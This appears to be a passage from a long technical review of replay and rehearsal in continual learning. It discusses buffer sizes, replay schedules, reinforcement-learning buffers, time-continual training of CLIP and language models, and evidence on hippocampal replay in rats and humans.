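*Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) examines how the total amount of replay affects old and new learning. Each episode is a linear regression problem with random, noisy data and its own ideal weights *w_t*. The learner has *p* weights and trains on *n* new examples and *s* stored ones, split equally among past episodes. A large model, with *p* > *n* + *s*, can fit every example exactly, and it settles on the exact fit whose weights are closest to its previous ones. A small model generally can't fit them all, so it finds the best compromise between them.

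Adaptation error is the squared distance between the learned weights and the ideal weights for the latest episode. As the number of stored examples, *s*, grows, this error falls in a small model but can fall and then rise in a large one. For eight identical episodes with a little noise, *n* = 1,000 examples each and *p* = 3,000 weights, the paper's formula gives an error of 0.040 without rehearsal, 0.0014 with 1,000 stored examples and 0.012 with 1,900. The error rises again because, as the total number of new and stored examples approaches the number of weights, the model can barely fit them all, and fitting their noise distorts the weights.

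Memory error is the average increase in error on earlier episodes since the model learned them. With two episodes and *q* = (*n* + *s*)/*p*, a large model has a memory error of

−*q*(1 − *q*)‖*w*₁‖² + *q*‖*w*₂ − *w*₁‖² + a noise term.

He and colleagues conclude from such formulas that more rehearsal reduces memory error only up to a point. The simplest case, with identical episodes and no noise, shows why this conclusion needs care. The table uses *p* = 4,000, *n* = 1,000 and ideal weights of length 1.

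| Stored examples | Error after episode 1 | Error after episode 2 | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 |

Memory error rises between 1,000 and 2,000 stored examples, even though the final error on the old material keeps falling, because the starting point falls faster. The starting point falls only because the formula counts the stored examples during the first episode, when the buffer is still empty.

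A related problem affects He and colleagues' finding that rehearsal has no effect on memory error in small models. Their formulas depend only on the sum *n* + *s*, so an old example counts as if it were another new one. A direct calculation for two episodes instead gives average fitted weights of (*n w*₂ + *s w*₁)/(*n* + *s*), which move towards the old solution as *s* grows. Rehearsal therefore protects old learning but somewhat weakens new learning.

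The experiments with deep networks provide better evidence that rehearsing old classes can make new ones harder to learn. On Tiny-ImageNet in 20 episodes, final adaptation error was 1.01 without rehearsal, 1.05 with 5% of the old data and 1.27 with 50%. On CIFAR-100, as rehearsal grew from 2,000 to 10,000 examples, accuracy on the newest classes fell for five of seven methods. It fell from 84.6% to 80.2% for iCaRL, but rose from 79.5% to 83.1% for FOSTER.

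On CIFAR-10, increasing rehearsal from none to 50% raised adaptation error from 0.20 to 0.38 when the stored examples were chosen at random, but only to 0.22 when they were chosen so that their average was close to their class's average.

These results concern the total amount of rehearsal. A buffer that holds only recent classes can be the same size as one that covers every class, so the harm to new learning is not in itself a reason to drop the older classes.

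### From ten examples to one, and from one to none

The expected squared error in estimating a class's average features from *b* randomly chosen examples is the variance of the class's features divided by *b*. Reducing ten examples to one makes this error ten times as large. Removing the last example leaves no estimate, and nothing in the loss depends on the class any more. Lanzillotta and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, because a network adapts its features to the examples it stores.

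Replaying fewer examples of a class makes the final layer's estimate of where the class lies less accurate. In a fully adjustable network, replaying none also removes the only training signal that directly keeps the class separate from others. Going from one example to none is therefore a different kind of change from going from ten to one, though the practical difference may be small if the one example is poorly chosen or rarely replayed.

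A class can also be replayed without stored examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a copy of the model generates examples of earlier material before each new episode. Replaying this text nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models that had little capacity left after pretraining. This requires a model that can generate good examples, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do.

The decay result does not apply to SHARP's frozen units, because neither the loss nor weight decay can change their incoming weights. The class averages these units produce therefore stay the same, even for a letter that the buffer dropped many episodes ago.

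## With a fixed budget, which past classes should be replayed?

When the final test counts every class equally, the safest use of a small budget is to replay at least one example of every past class. Beyond that minimum, schedules that concentrate on whatever the network is forgetting can beat equal shares, at least when the network is given the episode each image comes from. None of the classification experiments below supports giving the whole budget to the latest classes while all the weights can still change. Favouring recent classes works better when old data go out of date or the test mostly covers new material.

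### Does each extra example help less than the last?

Dividing the budget evenly among past classes gives the highest average accuracy if each extra example of a class adds less accuracy than the one before. But if the first example adds almost none and the next few add much more, giving some classes enough examples and others none can work better.

In Shaul-Ariel and Weinshall's CIFAR-100 experiments with plain replay, the gain per example first rose and then fell. The first example of each class added about 1.0 point over no protection, the next four added 7.9 (about two points each), and the next fifteen added 18.3 (a little over one each).

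A rough calculation, which assumes that a class's accuracy depends only on its own number of examples, suggests that concentrating the budget on fewer classes would help slightly with 100 slots but hurt with 500. With 100 slots, one example for each of 100 classes would add 1.0 point to average accuracy, while five for each of 20 classes would add 1.8. With 500 slots, five examples for each of 100 classes would add 8.9 points, while twenty for each of 25 classes would add 6.8.

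With ER-ACE, even that small gain disappears. The first example per class added about 15 points over no protection, the next four added about 12 in total, and the next fifteen added about another 12. Concentrating the budget therefore makes the most sense for a method that uses single examples badly, but this gives no basis for choosing which classes to keep.

### One slot per class

Chaudhry and colleagues compared storage rules in their CIFAR-100 test, which had 85 classes and known episodes. Besides reservoir sampling and the ring buffer, they tried a k-means rule. Like the ring buffer, it gives every class the same number of slots, but it fills them with the images nearest the centres of clusters within the class.

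The last column shows how many classes reservoir sampling should leave with no examples by the end, calculated from the buffer size.

| Slots per class | Reservoir | Ring buffer | k-means | Classes missing from the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 56.2% | 56.6% | 31 |
| 3 | 59.7% | 60.9% | 60.1% | 4 |
| 5 | 65.5% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 0.6 |
| 13 | 68.5% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 0 |

Reservoir sampling comes last when it stores no examples of many classes, but first once it covers almost all of them. With one memory slot per class, it trails by 3.5 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs, but it also came last among these rules on three other image collections. On photographs of birds, it scored 61.7% and k-means scored 67.9%.

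This is only a weak test of concentrating the memory on fewer classes. The 54 or so classes that remain in the reservoir have 1.6 examples each on average, so the network loses 31 classes and gains very few extra examples of the others. SHARP's rule drops more classes, but it keeps 25 examples of each remaining letter instead of two. Reservoir sampling also differs from SHARP in dropping classes at random instead of dropping the oldest.

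With 13 slots per class, the balanced rules reserved space for classes that had not arrived yet, so reservoir sampling's lead is not evidence against balance. After the first episode, the ring buffer held 65 images, 13 for each of five classes. The reservoir had already filled all 1,105 slots, with 221 images for each of the same classes. Chaudhry and colleagues also point out that the ring buffer's examples of old classes never change, which could make overfitting worse.

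They combined the two approaches in a hybrid rule:

1. Use reservoir sampling until some class has only one example left.
2. From then on, allow each class at most *B*/*K* examples, where *B* is the number of slots and *K* the number of classes seen so far. A class that already has fewer keeps all of them.
3. When a new class arrives, make room by overwriting examples of classes that have more than their share.

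With 85 slots and 40 classes, for example, each class may keep at most two examples. In a test with 85 slots, the hybrid did at least as well as the other rules throughout the sequence. It matched reservoir sampling early on, when the memory had plenty of room, and beat it later.

Dividing the budget equally among classes is still competitive. *Uniform Herding* gives every class the same number of images and updates their representations as the network changes. With 2,000 images, it reached 44.0% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for iCaRL and 28.6% for a static bank of examples.

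### The best moment to replay ten digits

A storage rule determines what the buffer holds, but the network doesn't have to replay all of it. *Learn the Time to Learn* (Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang, 2022) assumes that all the old data remain on disk and only training time is scarce. Before each episode, the method draws a small sample of old examples, and the network replays only those until the episode ends.

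In the first experiment, on the split digits, the network had ten stored examples of 0s and 1s and could replay them during only one of the later episodes. Final average accuracy was highest when it replayed them during the fifth and last episode.

A window of one episode would have replayed the 0s and 1s only in the second episode, right after the network learned them. If all the network's weights can change, the protection from that replay could wear off over the three episodes that follow.

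The result partly reflects when the network was tested. Replay in the last episode refreshes the old classes just before the test, and average accuracy at the end doesn't measure how the network performed before then. A system in constant use would also need to recognise its old classes during episodes 2 to 4.

### Searching for a schedule

Klasson and colleagues then looked for good schedules covering every episode. When there are *k* past episodes, they divide the replay memory into *k* equal parts and assign each part to any one of those episodes. In the third episode, the memory can therefore hold examples from only the first episode, only the second, or half from each. A five-episode sequence has 1 × 3 × 10 × 35 = 1,050 possible schedules, and a ten-episode sequence has about 10¹⁹.

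That is far too many to try, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Each trial picks a complete schedule, trains a network on the whole sequence and records its final accuracy on images set aside for validation. Later trials favour options with the highest value of

best accuracy so far with this option + *C*√(2 log *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the search has tried the option, *N* is the number of times it has reached that point in the sequence, and *C* is a constant. The second term is large for options that the search has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring them.

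With ten replayed examples, the search reached 97.9% accuracy on the split digits, compared with 94.0% for an equal split. On notMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces, it reached 94.6%, compared with 91.0%. The equal split's accuracy also varied more from run to run on the digits, by 4.3 points compared with 0.6 for the search.

The search could have produced a recent-only schedule, since one path through the tree replays only the previous episode each time. The CIFAR-100 schedule that Klasson and colleagues illustrate instead replays the first three episodes in similar amounts at first, then returns to them at varying intervals, much as students space out their revision. It replays the fourth and sixth episodes less at first, perhaps because they are easier or resemble other episodes.

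Simpler schedules also beat the equal split on CIFAR-100 with 100 replayed examples:

- An equal split among all past episodes scored 47.7%.
- Random proportions scored 53.8%.
- Replaying only episodes whose validation accuracy had fallen too far below its best scored 57.3%.

The clearest evidence for concentrating replay on some classes comes from a rule that skipped well-remembered episodes. It scored almost ten points higher than an equal split, which leaves about one example per class by the end of the sequence. But the rule selected episodes by how much the network had forgotten them rather than by age, and a skipped episode could be replayed later because its data were still on disk.

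### Two examples instead of one per class

In another test, only one example of each old class was available. The usual methods replayed all of these examples, while the search could replay only two at a time for the split digits and 50 for the larger collections. In Permuted MNIST, every episode has the same ten digits, but their pixels are scrambled in a new way.

| Collection | Replayed by the search | Accuracy with the search | Accuracy with one example of every past class |
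|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 2 | 96.07 ± 1.60% | 95.77 ± 1.12% |
| Permuted MNIST | 50 | 72.52 ± 0.54% | 69.85 ± 1.01% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50 | 50.70 ± 0.54% | 50.56 ± 1.07% |

Only the lead on Permuted MNIST is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Klasson and colleagues report that most of the differences in this test were not statistically significant. Matching the other methods with fewer examples is still useful when replay takes up training time. Two examples can cover at most two of the eight past digits in the last episode, so a class can evidently be left out of a round of replay without much harm.

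Missing a round of replay is safer here than it would be for SHARP's letters, because most of these tests, including those on the split digits, gave the network the episode's identity.

Klasson and colleagues also tested networks that had to choose among all classes. In these tests, they always kept at least one example of every past class in the memory so that the networks wouldn't completely forget the classes the schedule left out. The search distributed only the remaining slots. As the memory grew, the search beat an equal split by a clear margin on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but the equal split caught up on the shorter sequences.

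### Schedules without the trial runs

The search trains a network on the whole sequence repeatedly, which a system learning from a real stream of data can't do. Klasson and colleagues used it to show what good scheduling could achieve. As a more practical alternative, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that chooses the next mix of examples based on the network's validation accuracy on each past episode.

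The better of the two policies scored 83.9% on new orderings of CIFAR-10, while an equal split scored 81.0%. A simple rule, replaying whatever had fallen below a fixed accuracy, scored 83.7%. Results were mixed on datasets that the policy had not trained on. On notMNIST, it scored 92.6% and the equal split 91.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 92.1%, the equal split 92.8% and the rule based on forgotten episodes 94.1%. These scores are averages, and individual runs differed by several points.

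Both the policies and the simple rules need validation images from every past episode, so they don't suit a system that has to delete its old data. They also take time, and *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replay for language models, describes the same trade-off. Replaying at fixed intervals takes little compute but doesn't adjust to how forgetting develops, while schedules based on validation accuracy or training loss help the model retain more but require frequent evaluation.

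*EvoBrain* chooses which past task to replay by age, with a mild preference for older tasks, so it doesn't need to evaluate them. It pairs each batch of new data with one batch from a single past task. The amount of replay per new batch therefore stays the same as tasks accumulate, but each task is replayed less often.

### Many episodes or many examples of each

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* treats the number of past episodes in the buffer, *k*, separately from the number of examples from each, *l*. With *n* new examples, its basic limit on the gap between training loss and test loss is the average, over random choices of buffer, of

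√( 2*σ*² · *I* / (*kl* + *n*) ).

Here *σ* describes how widely the loss can vary, and *I*, the mutual information between the trained weights and the data, measures how much information the weights contain about the training examples.

The denominator depends only on the product *kl*. It is 50 + *n* for both fifty examples of one episode and ten examples of each of five episodes, so it gives no reason to choose more episodes over more examples of each. The mutual information could differ between the two buffers, but the paper gives no rule for how. It does prove that raising both *k* and *l* can never tighten the bound, so the bound is tightest with a single example from a single past episode.

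This doesn't establish what to store, because a small gap means only that training and test losses are similar, and both can be high. A network that guesses at random, for example, has almost no gap. The theory also assumes that the episodes in the buffer were chosen at random, so it doesn't cover a rule that always picks the latest ones.

The paper's bound also treats the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss over all episodes, but with a small buffer this requires giving the stored examples extra weight. The training loss counts every example once, so with 1,000 new examples and 50 stored ones, the newest episode accounts for 95% of it. Suppose a network has preset weights and ignores its training data. Its weights contain no information about the data, so the formula gives a gap of zero between training and test loss. Yet if the network happens to do better on the newest episode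 than on the old ones, its test loss, which covers all episodes, will be higher than its training loss.

The paper's experiments used a balanced buffer throughout, so they did not compare a few episodes in depth with many in outline.

### Going back over old episodes one by one

Changing the order of replay can improve results without dropping any classes. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* favours sequential rehearsal when episodes are dissimilar. The model learns the new episode first, then revisits the old ones one at a time, from oldest to newest. Every past episode has an equal share of the memory, as in the usual method of mixing old and new examples.

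The theory covers linear models with more weights than examples. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the ideal weights for two episodes and *σ*² is the amount of noise in the data, sequential rehearsal leads to less forgetting exactly when

(*ξ*₁‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖² + *ξ*₂*σ*²) / ‖*w*₁‖² > 1,

where *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ are positive constants. The left-hand side grows with the difference between the episodes and with the noise, so mixing wins only when both are small.

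For deep networks, the researchers used a hybrid method. They compared the direction in which each old episode would change the weights with the direction for the new episode. They set aside the least similar old episode to replay afterwards, if it was different enough, and mixed the rest with the new data as usual. The networks were given the episode's identity at test time.

On CIFAR-100, the hybrid raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.9% with five episodes and from 68.0% to 72.3% with twenty. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains were 2.2 and 3.5 points. When the researchers corrupted the images of one Tiny-ImageNet episode to make it less like the others, the hybrid cut forgetting by 13.3 points, compared with 3.7 without the corruption.

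So old classes don't have to be dropped for replay to work better as the sequence gets longer. In the theoretical version, the model revisits the most recent old episode last, which gives that episode a slight advantage. The researchers chose this order for convenience and don't think it is necessarily the best.

### Recent experience in reinforcement learning

Replaying only recent experience is standard practice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), most such programs still use the method of an early system for playing video games, which stores only the last million steps of experience and samples uniformly from them.

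Replaying only recent experience works reasonably well for a single game, but not for a series of different tasks. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car to cross five kinds of road junction, one after another. Each task lasted 10,000 steps, and a first-in-first-out buffer held the latest 1,000. By the end of a task, the buffer contained only the last tenth of that task, and the car forgot how to handle earlier junctions. With an unlimited buffer, it resisted forgetting and did better than networks trained on one junction each.

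Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term store and tried four rules for filling it. A form of reservoir sampling prevented forgetting at the junctions and was the best rule in all three settings they tried, including the split digits. Keeping experiences unlike the others in the store also worked at the junctions, but keeping the most surprising or the most rewarding ones did not prevent forgetting there.

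The rule that favoured variety had an advantage when tasks differed in length. After 2,000 steps on one junction and 25,000 on another, reservoir sampling gives the first junction only about 7% of the store. The variety rule kept more of the first junction's experiences and reduced forgetting of that junction.

The researchers kept a small buffer of recent steps alongside the long-term store because an agent trained from the store alone learned new tasks less well. This is a good reason to keep recent data in reinforcement learning, where the buffer also supplies new training data. In class-incremental learning, every training batch already includes new images, so the buffer doesn't need to supply them.

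Panahi and colleagues found that random long-term storage can even do worse than recency when there is only one task. The reason lies in how these programs learn. After an action in state *s* leads to a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, the program adjusts its estimate of the action's value towards

*r* + *γ* max_a *Q*(*s*′, *a*),

where *Q* is its own current estimate of an action's value and *γ* discounts future rewards. If the buffer has dropped the step that starts from *s*′, training never corrects that second estimate directly. The program then learns from a target that may be badly wrong.

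Endpoint Replay stores older experience as a chain to avoid this. Each link covers ten steps, adds up their rewards and ends where the next link starts, so training also corrects the estimate at every endpoint. A small buffer holds the latest steps in full. Each batch of 32 contains 28 examples from this buffer and four from the chain.

On twelve Atari games, this method did slightly better than the standard million-step buffer when it stored 100,000 steps and slightly worse when it stored 20,000. It beat a recent-only buffer of the same size in 82 of 120 paired runs with 100,000 steps and in 80 of 120 with 20,000. Reservoir sampling did worse than the recent-only buffer with 20,000 steps.

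Recency therefore beat random storage here, and a mixture of recent and older experience beat both. The problem with isolated steps doesn't arise with labelled images, because the label of a stored 0 doesn't depend on any other example. Old experience in a game can also mislead the program, since it shows what happened when the program played worse, whereas an old image of a 0 is as good an example as a new one.

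### Models that learn from dated web pages

Data can go out of date in other settings too. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were about 8% less accurate at matching images and text from 2021 and 2022 than models trained more recently. The gap was especially wide for captions that mentioned COVID-19.

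The remedy was new data, and the old data could be kept. Garg and colleagues continued training from the latest version of the model while replaying all earlier data. This performed about as well as retraining from scratch each time new data arrived and used 2.7 times less compute.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. A share *α* of each month's training went to the new collection, and all earlier months split the rest equally. In month *t*, each earlier month therefore received

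(1 − *α*)/(*t* − 1)

of the training. They compared *α* = 1/*t*, which treats every month the same, with *α* = ½.

The difference becomes large over a long sequence. In the smaller of the two training budgets, each month after the first had about 970 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Treating all months equally leaves only 8.5 million tokens for new pages in the last month. Reserving half for new pages gives them about 490 million and leaves about four million for each earlier month.

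Training only on new pages caused substantial forgetting of older collections. Treating all collections equally preserved performance on the older ones but reduced it too much on the current month. Reserving half the training for new pages was a better compromise. Combined with a learning rate that fell from month to month, it nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less compute.

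The successful recipe gives more weight to current pages, but it replays last month's pages no more than pages from ten years earlier. This makes it closer to constant replay over a full buffer than to replaying only a recent window.

The benefit of replay also depended on the subject. Replaying old pages helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a long-established programming library. It could hurt performance on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library that changes quickly. An old PyTorch page may describe a function that now works differently, so the model is better off forgetting it.

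### How much more would recent classes have to count?

In the thirteenth episode of the letters example, a window of one replays two past letters and leaves out 22. If the test counts every letter equally, accuracy on the two replayed letters must rise by an average of 11 points to offset an average loss of one point on the 22 omitted letters. A one-point gain would offset a one-point loss only if each replayed letter counted eleven times as much as each omitted one.

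A recent-only buffer can still be the better choice if the loss on the letters it leaves out is close to zero. SHARP reduces that loss by freezing units, and the loss is also smaller when old classes keep returning in the new data. A test that mostly covers recent material gives more weight to gains on recent classes, as with the forum questions, where the newest pages matter most. The standard benchmarks for class-incremental learning have neither returning classes nor a test weighted toward recent ones, since each class arrives once and counts equally at the end.

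## Do brains replay recent events more than older ones?

Rats and mice often replay a new experience in the sleep that follows it, and this replay fades over the next hours. To that extent the brain favours recent events, as Gurbuz and colleagues argued in support of SHARP. But recency is only one influence on replay, and often not the strongest. Rodents also replay places they visited earlier, and tend to replay new places more than familiar ones. People at rest seem to replay poorly learned material more than material they know well.

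### Reading a path from a rat's brain

Most of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. In a different environment, the cells change where and how strongly they fire, so researchers can tell which track a firing pattern belongs to.

While the rat rests or sleeps, the hippocampus produces short bursts of electrical activity at 140 to 250 cycles per second, called sharp-wave ripples. Many place cells fire during a ripple, often in the same order as on the track or in reverse. A replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about 20 times faster than the original experience (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*). Reactivation is a broader term for the same cells firing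 together again, in any order.

To work out which path a ripple contains, researchers first measure the rate *f_i*(*x*) at which each cell *i* fires at each position *x*. They then cut the ripple into windows of length *τ*, often about ten milliseconds, and count the spikes *n_i* from each cell. If all positions are equally likely beforehand and the cells fire independently, the probability of position *x* is proportional to

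Π_i *f_i*(*x*)^(*n_i*) exp(−*τf_i*(*x*)).

Suppose one cell fires ten times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, and a second cell does the opposite. If the only spike in a window comes from the first cell, the left end is ten times as likely as the right, or 91% against 9%. With dozens of cells, the estimate can be quite precise.

If the most likely position moves steadily along the track from window to window, the event may be a replay. Researchers check this by shuffling the data, for instance by swapping the cells' labels at random, and repeating the analysis at least 100 times. They count the event as a replay only if it fits a path better than nearly all the shuffled versions. Some kinds of shuffle make the test too easy to pass, so careful researchers require an event to pass with several kinds.

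This method can detect replay only of places the researchers have a map for, which usually means the track the animal has just run. In *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), about a third of the ripples mice produced on a maze matched a path through it. The rest might have been noise or replay of somewhere else. A high rate of replay for today's track therefore doesn't show that an animal replays today's experiences more than last week's.

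### Looking for replay in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they often use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. It can show that the pattern of activity evoked by a certain picture has returned. *Recurrence of task-related electroencephalographic activity during post-training quiet rest and sleep* points out that it lacks the resolution to follow individual cells as rodent studies do. It is also far too slow to capture a sequence that lasts a fifth of a second.

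Scalp electrodes are fast enough to follow replay, but they record the activity of very many neurons blurred together. Several studies have used these recordings, taken during sleep, to identify which category of picture a person had studied. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* cautions that this doesn't necessarily prove reactivation, because the studies did not test whether the activity seen during learning had returned.

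Recordings from electrodes implanted in patients' brains for medical reasons are more precise. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* found that neurons responding to particular people or things became active again during sleep, but their activity reflected the contents of an episode and not the order of events. The human results therefore don't fully match the rodent ones.

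The terms used in these studies can also mislead. In *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation*, twelve patients saw "remote" pictures before a rest period and "recent" ones after it, all on the same day. They showed more replay of the remote pictures during the rest, but they had not yet seen the recent ones, which served only as a baseline. The result therefore doesn't show that brains replay older events more than recent ones.

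### Sleep after a new experience

The first evidence for reactivation came from a 1989 experiment by Pavlides and Winson, which *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes. They located the area where a particular place cell fired, then either let the animal run through it or kept the animal out. Cells whose areas the animal had visited were more active during the sleep that followed.

Wilson and McNaughton extended this in 1994 by recording 50 to 100 place cells at once while rats foraged on a raised circular platform. Pairs of cells with overlapping areas fired together during foraging and again in the sleep afterwards, especially during ripples. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues report that the pairs did not show this pattern in sleep before the foraging.

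These experiments established that a new experience affects brain activity during the next sleep. Neither compared a recent experience with an older one, so they don't show that the brain replays recent events more, although they are often read that way. The sleep before the experience is a control for existing firing patterns, which matters because some groups of cells tend to fire together even before the animal has seen a place.

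### How fast reactivation fades

A better argument for recency is that reactivation weakens with time. To measure this, researchers often use explained variance, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Kudrimoti, Barnes and McNaughton. They compute how strongly each pair of cells fires together in three periods, namely the sleep before (B), the maze (M) and the sleep after (S). If *r*_MS is the correlation between the pairs' values on the maze and in the later sleep, and *r*_MB and *r*_BS are defined likewise, the explained variance is

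(*r*_MS − *r*_MB *r*_BS)² / [(1 − *r*_MB²)(1 − *r*_BS²)].

This is the share of the pattern in later sleep that the maze accounts for, after removing the pattern from earlier sleep. With *r*_MS = 0.5, *r*_MB = 0.2 and *r*_BS = 0.4, the share is 22%. Swapping the two sleep periods gives an estimate of the chance level, which is zero in this example.

Estimates of how long reactivation lasts vary widely. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, note that several laboratories found that replay decayed within the first hour of sleep, while more recent work has tracked it for hours and even days. In 2019, Giri and colleagues reported that reactivation lasted several hours after a novel experience. The same laboratory replicated this result in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, measuring explained variance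 in 15-minute windows after rats explored a new maze.

Novelty may explain some of the disagreement. The 2019 result and *Long-Lasting Novelty-Induced Neuronal Reverberation during Slow-Wave Sleep in Multiple Forebrain Areas* (Ribeiro, Gervasoni and colleagues, 2004) both concerned new environments. If animals replay a new maze for longer than a familiar one, the time since an experience can't by itself predict how much they will replay it.

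The reason replay fades is also unsettled. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues suggest that replay lowers a memory's priority, so the more often a memory replays, the less it replays later. This would differ from a preference for recent events, although the two would look similar over one night. The results on sleep loss fit this idea poorly. When researchers kept rats awake after the maze, there was virtually no reactivation in four of seven sessions, and in the other three it decayed faster than in natural sleep. Ripples continued at largely normal levels, so the memory seems to have stopped being reactivated during them without first being replayed many times.

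### Five rooms in seventy minutes

The most direct test of recency, *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* (Yagishita, Yokoi and colleagues, 2025), varied the age and novelty of experiences separately. Nine rats foraged in five rooms for ten minutes each, with five-minute rests in between. Rooms 1, 3 and 5 were familiar, and rooms 2 and 4 were new. The researchers compared the activity of 619 cells during a long rest before the first room with their activity during another long rest after the last.

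They recorded from two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, which receives input from CA3. For each cell, they asked whether the change in activity depended on the novelty of the rooms where the cell had a place field or on how long ago the rat had been there. They tried several rates of decay, and the best fit gave the five rooms weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the effect of a room faded gradually as the rat visited others.

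In both CA3 and CA1, a cell's overall firing rate in the final rest depended on how recently the rat had visited the room associated with that cell, but novelty made no clear difference. During ripples, novelty was the main influence on CA3 cells and recency had some effect, while neither had a reliable effect in CA1.

In CA1, pairs of cells showed more evidence of a recency effect. Pairs that had fired together in any of rooms 2 to 5 increased their joint activity more than other pairs did, but pairs that had fired together in room 1 increased theirs less than other pairs.

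Recency therefore had a measurable effect even after the researchers accounted for novelty, although it was clearest in background firing and weaker in the ripples where replay takes place. The time scale was very short, since the rats had left room 1 only an hour before they left room 5. They always visited the rooms in the same order, so the effect could come from the passing of time or from the number of other rooms they had seen since. Yagishita and colleagues favour interference, in which recent memories partly overwrite earlier ones. There were too few spikes to analyse the exact order of firing, so the study measured reactivation, not replayed paths.

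### Replay of other places

Gurbuz and colleagues cite *Awake replay of remote experiences in the hippocampus* (Karlsson and Frank, 2009) to support the claim that replay favours recent events. The paper is a poor choice because Karlsson and Frank found that when rats paused in one environment, they also replayed paths through another they had explored earlier. This remote replay was as common as replay of their current environment.

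According to *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, many other studies have found that awake replay favours paths that begin at the animal's current position and cross its immediate surroundings. Gurbuz and colleagues could have cited those studies instead, though a bias towards the animal's current location isn't quite a bias towards recent events. Karlsson and Frank's results don't show a preference for old memories either. "Remote" in their title means in another place, and the animal may have been there recently.

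Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, found that replay in rats did not favour the paths they had run most often in a session. The rats also replayed paths they had never run, apparently by joining pieces of familiar ones. Replay reflected all the routes physically available on the maze. A path the animal has never taken can't be a recent event, so some replay must have a purpose other than reviewing recent events.

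*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, a study Anna Gillespie presented in a 2021 seminar, used a task that encouraged rats to replay before they made a choice from memory. Their replay favoured places where they had earlier found a reward and places they had not visited recently, which is close to the opposite of favouring recent events. It did not predict where they went next.

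Replay can also avoid an experience in the few seconds after it happens. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, recorded large groups of place cells in freely moving rats and found that right after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just taken. An experience can evidently be suppressed for a moment and still be prominent in replay during that day's sleep, so whether replay favours recent events depends on the time scale.

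### Sixteen laps against one

Huelin Gorriz and colleagues measured how the amount of experience affects replay in sleep. On each of five days, rats ran on two new tracks. They ran 16 laps on the first, rested for ten minutes, and then ran one, two, three, four or eight laps on the second. After a two-hour sleep period, they returned to both tracks for about 15 minutes each and then had another hour to sleep.

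Four rats provided 19 sessions. The table shows averages, with sleep replay measured over the first half-hour of sleep.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laps on the first visit | 16 | 1 to 8 |
| Awake replays during the first visit | 53.1 | 9.5 |
| Replays per minute in the sleep after it | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Awake replays during the second visit | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| Replays per minute in the sleep after it | 1.6 | 2.2 |

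After the first visit, the rats replayed the 16-lap track more than the other track. They replayed the other track more when they had run more laps on it. The increase was less than proportional, since they had run on average more than four times as many laps on the 16-lap track but replayed it only 1.7 times as much.

This result goes against a simple recency rule, because the rats had visited track 2 last. The two memories differed in age by only ten minutes, and the larger number of laps easily outweighed that difference.

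After the second visit the preference reversed, and the rats replayed track 1 less than track 2, although they had now spent equal time on both. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues attribute the reversal to track 1 being more familiar, but recency could also explain it, because track 2 again came last. They acknowledge that the fixed order is a limitation, but point to earlier data that showed no significant effect of recency for two new tracks experienced for similar lengths of time.

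A rat's map of a track may be poor after a single lap, so the decoder might have missed some replays of the short track. The researchers therefore decoded the first sleep again using maps from the second visit, when the rats had run for 15 minutes on each track, and still found more replay of Track 1.

### What happens before sleep

During the first visit, the rats replayed both tracks at similar rates while awake, but they spent longer on track 1, so they replayed it more overall. During the second visit, they spent the same time on each track but replayed the less familiar one about 50% more often. In both cases, the track they replayed more while awake was also the one they replayed more in the following sleep.

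The number of awake replays accounted for 55% of the variation in sleep replay, compared with 35% for time on the track and 22% for the rate of awake replay. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues also tested theta sequences, which are rapid sweeps of place-cell activity from just behind a moving animal to just ahead of it. The number of theta sequences accounted for 39%, but it was almost the same on both tracks during the second visit, so it couldn't explain why the rats then replayed track 2 more.

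Yang and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) found a similar link within a single session. They recorded hundreds of neurons while mice ran a figure-eight maze for water, turning left and right on alternate trials. The neurons' collective activity drifted gradually from trial to trial. The researchers could use this drift to tell which part of the maze a replay covered and which block of five trials it came from.

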